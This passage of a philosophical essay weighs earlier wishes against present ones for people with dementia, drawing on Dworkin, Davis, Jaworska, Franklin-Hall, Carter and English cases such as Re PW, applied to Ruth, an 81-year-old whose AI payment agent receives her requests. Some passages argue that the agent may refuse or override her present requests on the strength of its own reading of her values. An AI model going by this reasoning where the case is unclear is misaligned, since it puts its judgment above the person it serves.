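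Margo enjoys her life, so the document appears to go against her interests. *Life's Dominion* answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern the quality of one's experiences, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. Critical interests concern whether one's life goes well by one's own convictions, and they can be satisfied without the person feeling anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy them, but it makes sense to look after a dead sailor's boat for his sake, because he cared about the boat's survival.

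Dworkin adds that the critical interests a person defined for herself while autonomous remain her most important interests after she has forgotten them. If so, Margo's best interests and her autonomy both favour following the document. Her pleasure in her novel matters, but less than her conviction about how her life should end.

Dworkin accepts that his view is austere. He holds that when a patient with serious dementia begs for life-prolonging treatment they once refused in writing, the patient's right to autonomy requires others to withhold it. He allows that others may be unable to do this, or may think it inhumane. But he regards those as reasons for violating the patient's autonomy, and he objects to presenting the treatment as respect for it.

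Critics such as Rebecca Dresser deny that matters like dignity can affect the well-being of patients who no longer understand them. One might also doubt that most people want their lives to be coherent to the very end. Porteri replies that anyone who has written an advance directive has shown that they want this. That is plausible for Margo's imagined document, which concerns her own death, but less so for Ruth's two words about frugality, which she wrote while setting up an AI agent to handle her payments.

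### How an interest could survive dementia

In *Surviving Interests and Living Wills*, John K. Davis points out that Dworkin believes such interests survive the loss of competence but gives no argument for this. Davis supplies one, and it covers people who will never recover.

Davis is concerned with investment interests, which people acquire by putting care or effort into something, such as a religion or their children's future. These differ from welfare interests, such as the interest in avoiding pain, which people have whether or not they value the thing in question. An investment interest normally ends when its holder stops caring. Davis describes a 65-year-old woman whose living will refused life support if she could not recover from a disability. The day before an operation on a clogged artery, she told her surgeon that life was worth living only if she could be healthy and independent.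 Soon afterwards, a stroke left her profoundly impaired. She cared about her independence until she lost the ability to care about it, and Davis asks whether losing that ability should count as ceasing to care.

Davis starts with a Jehovah's Witness who is asleep. She isn't thinking about her religion, but her interest in avoiding transfusions clearly continues. One explanation is that she will wake up and care about it again. Davis rejects this, because if she died in her sleep, she would still have had the interest until she died. Another explanation is that she is able to wake up by herself. He tests it by supposing that a new disease keeps her asleep without damaging her brain, and that no known treatment can wake her. Her doctor gives her blood, knowing that she has always refused it. A year later someone finds a cure, and she wakes up outraged.

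Davis expects most readers to agree that the doctor wronged her, and that he did so when he gave her the blood, before anyone knew there would be a cure. If so, her interest lasted through a condition that looked permanent. What this case shares with ordinary sleep is that no law of nature prevents her from regaining her mind. The same is true of a Witness with Alzheimer's disease, since a cure is physically possible even if nobody ever finds one. Davis concludes that an investment interest survives if it meets two conditions:

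- the laws of nature allow the person to regain the ability to understand what she cared about;
- she would affirm the interest if she regained that ability in the way closest to her actual circumstances.

Davis uses the second condition to distinguish losing the ability to care from ceasing to care. Someone who had really abandoned her religion would not take it up again if she recovered.

One objection is that Alzheimer's destroys brain tissue, while the imaginary sleeping disease does not. A cure might have to rebuild the patient's mind, and the rebuilt patient might be a new person who merely resembles the old one. Davis replies that this depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On some theories, a rebuilt mind belongs to the same person as long as a reliable process connects it to the original, and interests can survive even death. People who reject those theories can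 still say that the patient stays alive, and keeps her interests, while part of her brain functions. Either way, the argument depends on unsettled questions about identity and death.

Influence from other people raises a more practical difficulty. Davis imagines an easily led man with incurable dementia who believes in Scientology only while Scientologists surround him. Whether his interest survives depends on who would be with him if he recovered. He would lose his faith in an ordinary hospital but keep it in one run by Scientologists. Davis thinks the test handles this case well, but it would be awkward for Ruth. If she is just as easily led, whether her wish to leave the house to her daughters survives could depend on whether the neighbour would be at her bedside when she recovered, and the neighbour could affect that by moving in.

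Davis's conclusion also doesn't show how much a surviving interest should count against Ruth's present comfort. He concludes only that if an interest survives, what she cared about still has some moral value because she cared about it. He treats the authority of a person's earlier choices as a separate question. His thesis, *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking*, argues that others should follow the patient's most inclusive preference, meaning the one she preferred to satisfy over competing preferences. This will almost always be the latest preference if she is competent, but it may be an earlier one if her capacity is declining.

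This helps sort Ruth's instructions. Her rule against paying strangers who telephone would be pointless unless she expected that she might one day want to pay one. When she wrote it, she probably had in mind both that future wish and her wish to refuse, and chose between them. But nothing suggests that she ever compared frugality with the pleasure of a drive to the coast at 81.

### Whether the later person is still Ruth

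All these arguments assume that the woman who wrote the instructions at 74 and the woman making requests at 81 are the same person. Dworkin acknowledges this and admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia. Ruth can claim a right to control her own future, but that right would not extend to somebody else's.

The doubt comes from theories that base personal identity on psychology. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses versions in which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if enough memories and traits connect them, directly or through overlapping chains. Severe dementia might break so many of these connections that the original person no longer exists. Her instructions would then come from someone else, and the present patient would have no more reason to follow them than a stranger's.

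Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that this could happen but still find some authority for the earlier wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that if the patient is still a person, she has a person's rights, and no one else may take over her affairs. If she is no longer a person, the earlier person has "something like a property right" over her, much as people have some right to decide what happens to their own corpse. Buchanan's *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, which defends what he calls a compromise position, argues that neurological dementia can destroy some of the preconditions for being a person. In that case, there is no new person whose claims could compete with the earlier person's. But a patient who has lost these capacities can still feel pleasure and fear, so a right over her is very different from a right over a corpse, and the encyclopedia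 notes that the property claim needs further defence.

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, doubts that the earlier interests carry over to the later patient, even if she is the same individual. People have a special concern for their own past and future, and he thinks this concern should weaken as the psychological ties between stages of a life weaken. He still favours the earlier wishes in a case like Margo's, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and accounts for most of the life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* objects that the weak ties must also reduce the directive's authority. The objection seems sound, because Ruth at 74 would have little claim to control her life in dementia if she had little reason to care about it.

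Dworkin replies that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, though he gives his reasons elsewhere. David DeGrazia offers one way to defend the claim. Human beings may be essentially conscious minds of some simpler kind, in which case someone could lose the capacities of a person without ceasing to exist.

Nancy Rhoden, a law professor, also objected to treating the past and present patient as two different people. In *The Limits of Legal Objectivity* (1990), she argued that if earlier decisions lost their force when a patient became incompetent, doctors could wait until a Jehovah's Witness had bled enough to become incompetent, and then transfuse him. This is a strong argument against ignoring earlier decisions altogether, but it helps less in Ruth's case, because a bleeding, unconscious Witness is not asking for anything. Someone could respect his refusal and still think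 that Ruth's present wishes should prevail where they conflict with her old ones.

Porteri appeals to how people think about dementia. Those who fear a diagnosis are worried about their own future, and a family that says "Dad is no longer Dad" still treats him as their father. She also cites Robert Olick on the practical consequences of the identity objection. If severe dementia ended a person's existence, her family might have to mourn her while her body was still alive, and lawmakers would have to revise family law and insurance contracts. These consequences make the theory hard to accept in practice, but they don't prove it false.

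The objection is also self-defeating when applied to property. If Ruth had ceased to exist, her house and savings would presumably have gone to her heirs, and the woman who is now 81 would have no money to send to the investigator and no house to leave to the neighbour. Anyone who wants the agent to obey her present requests about Ruth's money has to assume that she is Ruth. She also still makes plans and knows what she enjoys, so her condition is much less severe than the cases for which philosophers designed the objection.

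### When an earlier wish has authority

Even if Ruth is the same person, Dworkin's argument gives her earlier instructions precedence only if she has lost the general capacity to run her life. Someone with mild dementia keeps the right to decide as long as her choices are reasonably stable, broadly continuous with her past and no more inconsistent than other people's. Her new decision then replaces her old one, as the competent Witness's plea did.

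This general capacity cannot come and go with good and bad days. Dworkin describes a patient who regains command of her life from time to time, but has very different or even contradictory wishes each time. He argues that she is not autonomous even when lucid, because giving structure to a life takes longer than a lucid spell lasts.

Dworkin also requires that the earlier wish was an actual decision made with the present circumstances in mind, which rules out relatives' reconstructions of what the person would have wanted. He mentions a Massachusetts case in which a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's care by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity, and so would not have wanted to live without it. Dworkin thinks this argument has nothing to do with precedent autonomy, because it lets others construct the life they think would suit the patient. In his view,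 such guesses are only evidence of the person's best interests. He therefore doubts that substituted judgment and best interests are two independent tests, although medical ethics conventionally ranks one above the other.

### Ruth's three requests

The case for following Ruth's earlier wish is strongest for the $18,000, because her rule covers exactly this kind of call. Even the evidentiary view gives the rule some support, because at 74 she could think about such calls without being frightened. Paying now would only give her some relief from her fear, which may not last beyond the next call.

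But if Ruth's dementia is mild and she is still in charge of her life, the agent cannot rely on precedent autonomy. Her order to pay would count as a new decision, like the competent Witness's. The agent would then have to object that the caller is deceiving her.

Dworkin's argument also gives some support to the instruction about the house. Ruth's wish to provide for her daughters is a clear example of a critical interest, and it could be satisfied after her death, when she would experience nothing. But she may have written the instruction assuming that her daughters would look after her, and never considered what she would want if she depended on a neighbour for years. She may also have valued gratitude all her life, in which case the new will could fit her character as well as the old one does. Dworkin's argument would then support the neighbour's claim, provided that Ruth is still in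 charge of her life and the neighbour has not pressed her into making the new will.

The argument for following Ruth's earlier wish is weakest for the taxi outings. To treat "live frugally" as a ban on taxis, the agent has to guess from her character, so under Dworkin's own rules the agent should decide by her best interests if she can no longer decide for herself. Thrift could still count as a critical interest if she saw it as part of living well, but not if she valued it only as a means to security.

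Dworkin suggests that a radical break with former values may be a sign of lost capacity. This can also lead to circular reasoning, because an agent could treat Ruth's new spending as proof that she can't decide, and then use her old thrift to justify stopping it. One new taste is weak evidence of lost capacity, particularly if most of her other choices are still in character.

The argument would be much stronger if Ruth had written something more specific at 74, such as "If I get dementia and start wanting to spend money on outings, don't pay for them, even if they make me happy." If her dementia then left her unable to run her life, she would meet both of Dworkin's conditions. Respecting her autonomy, as he understands it, would require the agent to refuse each time she asked for a taxi.

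## Arguments for following the person as they are now

Several philosophers and lawyers would book Ruth's taxi even if she had written at 74 that nobody should. Some think decisions should serve her present welfare. Others think many people with dementia still hold values that deserve the same respect as anyone else's. Still others argue that an illness can change a person's values as legitimately as any other experience. An agent has to distinguish these positions because Ruth can ask for something that is bad for her now or that conflicts with her current values.

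### Present welfare

According to *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in a 1986 article that a patient's interests depend on the physical and mental capacities the patient still has. Privacy may matter to the well-being of an ordinary competent adult, but she called it "nonsense" to say the same of many patients whose minds are severely impaired. Ruth is much less ill than that, but an agent who followed Dresser would ask whether thrift still means anything to Ruth before letting it limit her pleasures.

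Dresser replied to Dworkin in 1995. As Carter (2022) reports in *Advance Directives*, she argued that people who write a directive before they fall ill don't know what living with dementia is like or what treatments will be available. She also doubted Dworkin's division between critical and experiential interests, because many people take life one day at a time. For them, a pleasant afternoon may be part of what makes a life good.

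Tom Beauchamp and James Childress accept part of this argument in their widely used textbook of medical ethics. They generally rank a patient's earlier wishes above best interests, but make an exception for Margo, the contented woman in Dworkin's example. Soofi (2022), in *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, points out that Margo isn't unusual, since many nursing home residents have lost a great deal and still enjoy their days. The exception could therefore cover most of the cases the rule applies to. Soofi would let earlier wishes inform decisions without dictating them.

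Franklin-Hall illustrates an awkward consequence of the present-welfare view with the invented case of Mr. Amato, who lives contentedly in a care home and wanders around the common areas half dressed. His children know that he once thought privacy essential to a dignified life. If he can no longer care about privacy, Dresser's view gives the staff no reason to dress him for his own sake, which many people would find hard to accept. Franklin-Hall adds that destroying the manuscript of a man's last book would seem to harm him even if he had forgotten writing it.

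### What people imagine dementia to be like

Negative images of dementia often shape what people ask for in advance. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) argue in *That was just your life* that these images usually show the condition in its most severe form, as the destruction of a life.

In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* (2018), Volhard, Jessen and colleagues tested how much such pictures affect choices. They asked 278 healthy women aged 19 to 89, recruited near Bonn, to rate how likely they would be to accept life-sustaining treatment in five medical emergencies, from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). The researchers randomly assigned 185 women to imagine that they had advanced dementia, and 93 to imagine that they were frail and dependent but mentally clear. Those who imagined dementia were less willing to accept treatment, by about a third of a standard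 deviation (d = 0.34).

The 185 women then watched one of two films, each six and a half minutes long, which the researchers had cut from the same documentary about a woman with dementia. One film showed tasks she could no longer manage, while her relatives described what she had lost. The other showed what she could still do. Afterwards, the 88 women who saw the favourable film were more willing to accept treatment than the 97 who saw the unfavourable one (d = 0.45, confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74). The films made a clear difference only for antibiotics against pneumonia and surgery on an aneurysm (a weakened artery that may burst), both of which usually lead to full recovery. The researchers found no significant effect for a feeding tube, chemotherapy or artificial feeding in a coma.

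The women rated imaginary treatments and didn't sign anything, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. No group imagined dementia without seeing a film, so the favourable film may have raised willingness, or the unfavourable one may have lowered it. The experiment also doesn't show which film was more accurate. But if a few minutes of film can change answers about antibiotics, an agent should hesitate to treat a general instruction as a considered judgment about life with dementia. In Ruth's case, this weakens "live frugally" more than her rule about callers, because she didn't have to imagine dementia to know that a stranger on the telephone might be lying.

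### The capacity to value

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts that earlier wishes should guide decisions for some people, but thinks Dworkin turns to them too soon. Dworkin requires a sense of one's life as a whole. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska requires only the capacity to value, which is the ability to hold something as good or right, and not merely to want it. As Carter explains, three features distinguish valuing from wanting:

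- the person believes she is right to value the thing;
- her sense of her own worth depends partly on living up to it;
- its importance to her doesn't depend on what she herself will experience.

Jaworska describes a patient who forgets new events, doesn't know what day it is and gets lost on the way to the bathroom, but who volunteers for research because she thinks she ought to "help her fellow man". Unlike a desire for a biscuit, this is a conviction about how to behave, and she holds it even though she could not fit it into a plan for her life.

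On this account, autonomy begins with having convictions, and a person may need help to act on them. Research on planning suggests that people with dementia can still pursue goals with help. Soofi describes a study in which older people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease attempted a complicated route. None reached the destination, but they could make smaller plans in familiar situations when the information they needed was easily available. Ruth may similarly know that she wants to see the coast but be unable to arrange the journey.

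In later work, Jaworska lowered the standard from valuing to caring, which means a strong and lasting emotional attachment to something. Ruth would probably meet the lower standard if she talked about the coast all week and was downcast when a trip fell through. She would meet the higher one if she also thought it right to spend some of her money on seeing it. If she only enjoyed the ride once she was in the car, she might meet neither.

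Franklin-Hall objects that on Jaworska's account an old value could stop counting and then count again. He imagines Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and is giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. At 85 she still cares about making other people happy, so on Jaworska's account her old wish has no bearing on her interests. If she has lost the ability to care about anything by 88, the old wish becomes relevant again. But a clock she gave away at 85 will be gone by then, and her family could have predicted the problem. An agent who acts only on present values should therefore be more careful with gifts than with outings, which don't give away her property.

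### Values that change with the illness

Someone could accept that Ruth values her outings and still object to how she came to value them. The ethicist Karin Jongsma distinguishes losing values from choosing them. In her example, an athlete who can no longer run after an accident decides to stop valuing running and develops new values. Someone with dementia may appear to do the same but has only forgotten the old ones. Jongsma and her colleagues also doubt that people with dementia can form new values, which they think require time and reflection. They think only passing wishes remain. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* reports a similar argument that dementia removes a person's values rather than changing them.

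In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh argues for giving weight to what patients want after the illness begins. She observes that clinicians tend to do this, whereas most philosophers have favoured what patients wanted before. She compares dementia to other transformative experiences, which change how people see themselves in ways they could not have foreseen. Ruth's new spending might then reflect something she has learned from being ill, such as that her savings are of little use to her unless she spends them.

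Franklin-Hall agrees that an agent should consider what a person may have learned from the illness, but he thinks Walsh is too pessimistic to suggest that others can never reasonably infer what caused a change. If a devoted grandmother stops caring about her grandchildren after she can no longer recognise them, memory loss is a much better explanation than new insight.

In *The problem of value change*, Anand Sergeant replies to Jongsma that few people choose their values. He also tests her distinction with a hypothetical case. As a teenager, Carl looks after his grandmother until dementia leaves her unable to recognise him. He later tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending care if he ever reaches that stage. A car crash then destroys his memories of her illness but leaves him able to make decisions. When his doctor reminds him of his instruction, Carl says that recognising his family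 no longer seems relevant to his care. Carl didn't choose to forget, but Sergeant thinks others clearly should respect his new preference.

In a second version, Carl loses the same memories to Alzheimer's disease. He now enjoys the company of other patients, the birds and the newspaper. He says life is simpler and he has learned to enjoy what remains. Sergeant argues that these values deserve respect as well, even if Carl no longer has the capacity to change his directive.

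One objection is that only the first Carl can make a new decision. Sergeant replies that autonomy declines gradually, so someone who fails a formal assessment can still have some of it. He recommends a form of substituted judgment in which the decision-maker asks what Carl would want now if he had the capacity to decide. If others can no longer interpret a patient's values at all, Sergeant would follow an earlier directive only where it suits the patient's present interests.

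Carl's first case is a good argument against Jongsma because it shows that an unchosen change can still deserve respect. It doesn't settle the second case, because Franklin-Hall distinguishes the two differently. In his view, a new value replaces an old one only if the person can still understand and appreciate why the old one mattered. The injured Carl can reconsider his instruction once someone reminds him of it, but the Carl with Alzheimer's may be unable to, in which case his old value still has some weight. Franklin-Hall thinks old and new values can both count, so Carl's pleasure in the birds and the newspaper still matters too.

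An agent could apply this by asking Ruth about her thrift. She might say, "I was always afraid of running out, but I'm 81 and there's plenty left." That would be a change of mind, even if dementia had helped cause it. If she could not see why anyone would save money, Franklin-Hall would say her old value still counts. But one blank look would not show that she couldn't understand saving, since she might be tired or find the question dull.

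### Whose wishes the public would follow

*Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (2024), by Toomey, Lewis, Earp and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,445 Americans on which wishes should prevail. Participants read about a patient who had stated a treatment preference while able to decide, then expressed the opposite preference after serious cognitive decline. Some imagined themselves as the patient, while others judged on behalf of a friend or a stranger.

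Participants were more likely to favour the earlier preference when they imagined themselves as the patient, and more likely to defer to the later one when they were judging for someone else. This is a problem for anyone who acts for another person. A daughter may honour her mother's present wishes out of respect, although her mother, if asked in advance, would have wanted her earlier wishes followed, and the daughter may even want the same for herself.

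The answers do not fit well with cognitivism, the view that a decision deserves respect if the person's mind was working well enough at the time, because a consistent cognitivist would give the same answer for herself as for a stranger. *How to End Our Stories* (Toomey, 2021) contrasts cognitivism with essentialism, the view that a decision deserves respect if it is consistent with the person's defining values. Participants may have been trying to follow the person's defining values in every case, but with different evidence about what those values were. Later research found that people judging for others relied more on rules of thumb, such as presuming that an expressed preference is authentic.

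The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that the sample in the 2024 study did not represent even the American population. The study also concerned medical treatment, so people might answer differently about money. And a majority could be wrong about whose wishes should prevail. An agent therefore should not assume Ruth would have wanted the deference that most people show to others.

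### When a request defeats the person's own values

A request can conflict with something the person values at the same moment. One of Jaworska's examples is a man with dementia who badly wants a new truck. He also values his grandchildren's financial security, but does not see that his agent would endanger it by paying for the truck.

Dementia makes this kind of conflict more likely. People with Alzheimer's disease often keep the emotional side of valuing after their planning and reasoning are badly impaired. But connecting a truck with his grandchildren's future requires the man to look ahead, keep several facts in mind and question his own enthusiasm. He can therefore love his grandchildren as much as ever and still ask for something that would harm them. An agent who ignored all his earlier instructions and cared only about the man as he is today would still have a reason to refuse.

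Work on supported decision-making, in which helpers assist people in making their own decisions, discussed the truck example in 2021. A helper should first try to persuade the man and look for a decision they can both accept, perhaps hiring a truck for a weekend. If nothing dissuades him and the purchase would undermine what he values, the helper should override him. The helper doesn't have to show that buying a truck is unreasonable by other people's standards, because the justification comes from the man's own values.

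Jaworska's distinction also helps to separate support from manipulation, which gives people with dementia some protection. If helpers only had to follow the man's preferences, a dishonest one could encourage him to want things that benefited the helper. A helper who has to serve the man's values must explain how each choice fits them.

Franklin-Hall gives another reason to look beyond a person's immediate reaction. He imagines Jay, an estranged father who longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She forgives him in a voicemail, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. It would be strange to conclude that her forgiveness had stopped mattering to him. To find out what he valued, one has to ask how he would have responded if he had felt better.

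It is hard to show that a purchase would undermine one of the person's values. If the grandfather has $600,000, a $50,000 truck may leave his grandchildren almost as secure as before. The agent has to calculate the effect on them and check that he still cares about them. Relatives can't settle this alone, because the son who says "he always put the children first" may expect to inherit the money. The grandfather's own statements about his grandchildren, preferably made to someone with nothing to gain, are better evidence.

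### Will and preferences in the UN disability convention

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires measures relating to legal capacity to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as a rejection of substituted decision-making. It called on governments to replace systems in which others decide in a person's best interests with ones that support the person's own decisions. The committee said that if significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

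This reading protects Ruth's outings well, since a finding that she lacks capacity would not entitle anyone to overrule her. It is less clear about what a supporter should do when she insists on paying the investigator. The committee calls for protection against undue influence but also upholds the right to take risks and make mistakes. English law conflicts with the committee's reading because it still allows decisions in a person's best interests. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* raises the practical difficulty that some people with dementia eventually cannot communicate even with every possible support, so someone else has to decide.

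The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning their deeply held and fairly stable values and commitments, from their preferences, meaning what they currently say they want. He argues that the two can conflict, and that the will should take priority when they do. On this reading, an agent who refuses to buy the truck acts on the man's will against his preference, and need not appeal to best interests.

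Szmukler's distinction resembles Jaworska's but puts more weight on stability over time, so it leaves more room for values from before the illness. It works best for someone in a temporary crisis, such as a psychotic episode, whose usual values are likely to return. But in dementia, a new preference may last for years. After two years of weekly drives to the coast, it would be hard to argue that Ruth's frugality was her will and the drives were only a preference.

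### Following the authentic wish

Carter proposes that decision-makers follow a person's authentic wishes, whether old or new. This single test would replace both respect for autonomy and best interests. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Christman, she counts a desire as authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. A decision-maker can do this reflecting for the person, based on her behaviour, stated preferences and usual mood.

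The answer depends heavily on which version of the person the decision-maker imagines. Carter imagines Margo as she is today, still with dementia but able to reflect. Because Margo will never recover, Carter sees no point in asking what she would think without the disease. Her steady contentment suggests that she would stand by her wish to live, so Carter would overrule a directive refusing simple, harmless life-saving treatment. When a condition is temporary, Carter does ask what the person would think without it. A Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood only while delirious would probably disown the plea once the delirium passed, so Carter doesn't consider it authentic.

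When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall imagines the person just before her impairment began, able to see her later life and sympathise with it, and aware that she is about to live it. Davis tests for surviving interests by imagining that the person recovers. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about Ruth's taxis.

| Method | Whom the agent imagines | Probable answer about the taxis |
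|---|---|---|
| Carter | Ruth at 81, still with dementia but able to reflect | Book them, if she is consistently happy with them |
| Franklin-Hall | Ruth before her impairment, having seen her life at 81 | Book them, unless thrift matters more to her than that pleasure |
| Davis | Ruth recovered from dementia | Her interest in thrift survives if she would take it up again |

Franklin-Hall admits that his method may seem to favour the past, but argues that only someone without the impairment can consider both points of view. Carter could reply that the unimpaired person no longer exists to enjoy or resent the result. Neither argument seems decisive, but an agent can be much more confident in a choice that both methods support.

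Carter's test also leaves a role for written instructions. She imagines that Margo refused resuscitation both because she didn't want to live longer with dementia and because she didn't want a violent procedure that would probably fail if she were frail. Margo's present happiness undermines the first reason, but nothing suggests that she has become more willing to suffer pain for a small chance of survival. Carter would therefore respect the refusal. She recommends that people discuss their reasons when they write a directive, since nobody can otherwise tell whether those reasons still apply. If Ruth had added a sentence explaining why she wanted to live frugally, her agent would have far less to guess.

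### What Ruth values at 81

An agent who follows Ruth as she is now can still refuse to send the $18,000. The payment would use up money she could spend on the outings she enjoys, which makes her case similar to the truck example. She would probably disown the request if she understood who the caller was, so refusing also fits Carter's test.

Ruth's false belief may still express a real value. Perhaps she is proud to be helping the police catch a criminal. Paying the caller wouldn't serve that value, but reporting him would, and the agent could offer to help her do it. She might also accept this more easily than a lecture about fraud, because she could still help the police.

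Present welfare is the weakest guide when the decision is about the will. Ruth will be dead when it takes effect, so its contents can affect her welfare now only through how she feels and how others treat her. If the neighbour would be kinder after Ruth signed, Dresser's approach could count in favour of signing. An agent should be wary of that result because it rewards anyone who makes their kindness conditional on a legacy.

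Ruth's present values are a better guide, but the agent has to find out what they are. She may want to thank the neighbour while assuming that her daughters will have the house, not realizing that the new will prevents this. The agent could ask her about both when the neighbour is away. If both matter to her, a smaller gift to the neighbour might serve her values better than the old plan or the new will. If she no longer mentions her daughters, Ms. Bell's case suggests asking whether she has changed her mind about them or can no longer understand what providing for them meant to her.

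Almost all these positions support the taxi outings, and would even if Ruth had banned them in writing, although Franklin-Hall and Szmukler would give her old thrift some weight. The best reason to refuse would be something else Ruth values now. If the fares began to use up the money that pays for her care at home, and she still badly wanted to stay there, the agent would have a reason to cut back the outings, whatever she wrote at 74. The agent could start by looking for a cheaper way to get her to the coast.

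## Binding oneself in advance and who can undo it

Ruth told her agent never to pay strangers who telephone, but not what to do if she later ordered it to pay one. At 74, she could have covered this with a self-binding directive, in which someone with capacity tells others to disregard her later requests to the contrary. Lawyers also call this a Ulysses contract. In the Greek story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship towards them, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast and ordered them to hold their course whatever he did.

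### How a self-binding directive works

Psychiatric patients have an obvious use for such a directive. Someone whose mania returns every few years may know that she will refuse the medicine she is always glad of afterwards. While she is well, she can write down:

- what will bring the directive into force, such as the return of particular symptoms;
- what she wants others to do then, such as admit her to hospital;
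- which of her later requests they should ignore, such as a demand to go home;
- what she would have to do to cancel the directive.

She also needs evidence that she had capacity when she wrote it. In *Advance Decisions*, the English barrister Ruck Keene (2026) advises people to have a suitable person confirm their capacity at the time if others might later question it. He cites a 2012 case about a woman with severe anorexia, in which the judge said that courts should not uphold an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment if the evidence of capacity is doubtful.

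Someone else has to decide when the directive takes effect, because the maker will probably deny that anything is wrong. For mental health directives, Washington State law assigns the decision about incapacity to a court, two health care providers, or one provider and one mental health professional. At least one of the professionals must examine the person. Without a rule like this, a relative who disliked a request could announce that the directive had taken effect.

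A patient with mania usually recovers and can then change a directive that worked badly. Someone with dementia probably won't get that chance, so the choice of rule for cancelling a directive matters more for them.

### Three cancellation rules

Under an objection rule, any later objection cancels the directive, whatever the maker's state of mind. Nobody has to assess her capacity, and nobody can force something on her because of an old document. But the rule makes the directive useless in the situation it was meant for. Ulysses' crew would have untied him as soon as he asked, and the "investigator" would only have to persuade Ruth to tell her agent to ignore her earlier rule.

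People who expect others to give way to their later objections may also act too early. In *New VSED Advance Directive*, Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025) describe two American women with Alzheimer's disease, Jane and Cindy, who stopped eating and drinking while they could still decide to. Jane died after nine days and Cindy after sixteen. Cindy, a palliative care doctor, said she was giving up "a few good days to avoid bad years". Pope and colleagues think people in this position act partly from fear that nobody will follow their instructions later, and have written a directive intended to make such early deaths unnecessary.

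Under a capacity rule, a person can cancel her directive only while she has capacity. This protects the directive from being cancelled because of the symptoms it was written for, but assessors can misjudge capacity, and a capable person may cancel her directive because someone has lied to her.

Some people are afraid to record wishes they may be unable to take back. In *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, a Dutch case manager reported that people with dementia feared others would act on wishes they had recorded but no longer held. One nursing home resident had refused resuscitation in her care plan, but for three years she put off accepting the red sticker that would mark this on her folder. She was worried that nobody would look after her if she broke a leg.

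The remaining option is to let the person making the plan choose in advance which of her later objections will count. One person can ask others to hold her to the plan, while another with the same diagnosis can ask them to drop it if she seems distressed. But each must choose before she knows what the illness will be like. Critics who doubt that a person's earlier self should govern her later life will also doubt that it should decide when the plan can be cancelled.

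A directive that is hard to cancel can also protect the wrong person. If the neighbour had helped Ruth, at 79, write a directive requiring the agent to ignore anything she later said in her daughters' favour, a strict rule on cancelling it would help the neighbour keep control.

### Contrary conduct in English law

English law comes closest to the objection rule. A person can use an advance decision under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* only to refuse medical treatment. If the decision is valid and covers the treatment, doctors must follow it even if doing so is against the patient's best interests. Section 25(2) makes it invalid if the patient withdraws it while she has capacity, or later gives an attorney authority over the same treatment. Under section 25(2)(c), it is also invalid if she "has done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining [her] fixed decision".

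Ruck Keene concludes that nobody can validly instruct others to ignore their own later contrary behaviour. The woman with anorexia had written such an instruction, and the judge said he would have held it invalid. In an earlier case, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), Mr Justice Munby had compared an irrevocable refusal of life-saving treatment to signing oneself into slavery.

It is less clear whether conduct counts after the maker has lost capacity. On a narrow reading of section 25(2)(c), it doesn't. That rule is clear, but it might require doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it. In *Re QQ* (2016), the judge remarked that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not by themselves have invalidated her refusal. In *Re PW* (2021), Poole J took a wider view and held that both words and actions can count, before or after the loss of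 capacity.

That case concerned Mrs W, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life. In 2001 she had signed a document refusing blood under any circumstances, even if her life was in danger, until she revoked it in writing. In September 2021 she went into hospital vomiting blood from a stomach tumour. Her haemoglobin fell to 5 grams per decilitre; the normal range is 12 to 15. Her surgeon thought a sudden bleed would almost certainly kill her, but she might live another five to ten years with a transfusion and further treatment.

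A geriatrician interviewed her twice in one afternoon. At three o'clock she said she would accept blood if it would save her life, provided it was free from disease. He came back half an hour after that conversation ended, and she refused blood. When he told her she would die, she answered that in that case she would die, and that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

The geriatrician wrote in his notes that day that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. When he gave evidence that night, he had changed his mind because her second set of answers now seemed formulaic to him. If the court had accepted his first opinion, her latest refusal would have been final. One careful doctor reached both conclusions within hours, which shows how fragile a capacity rule can be.

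Poole heard the case by telephone between 11.45 pm and 3.25 am. He found that Mrs W lacked capacity and that her advance decision was no longer valid, for three reasons:

- in 2020 she had given her children, who were hostile to her religion, authority over her health care, without mentioning blood;
- earlier in 2021 she had asked the hospital to remove a "do not resuscitate" notice, again without mentioning blood;
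- in the three o'clock interview she had said she would accept a transfusion.

He added that even if her two answers that afternoon carried equal weight, her refusal was hardly fixed. He then decided that a transfusion was in her best interests.

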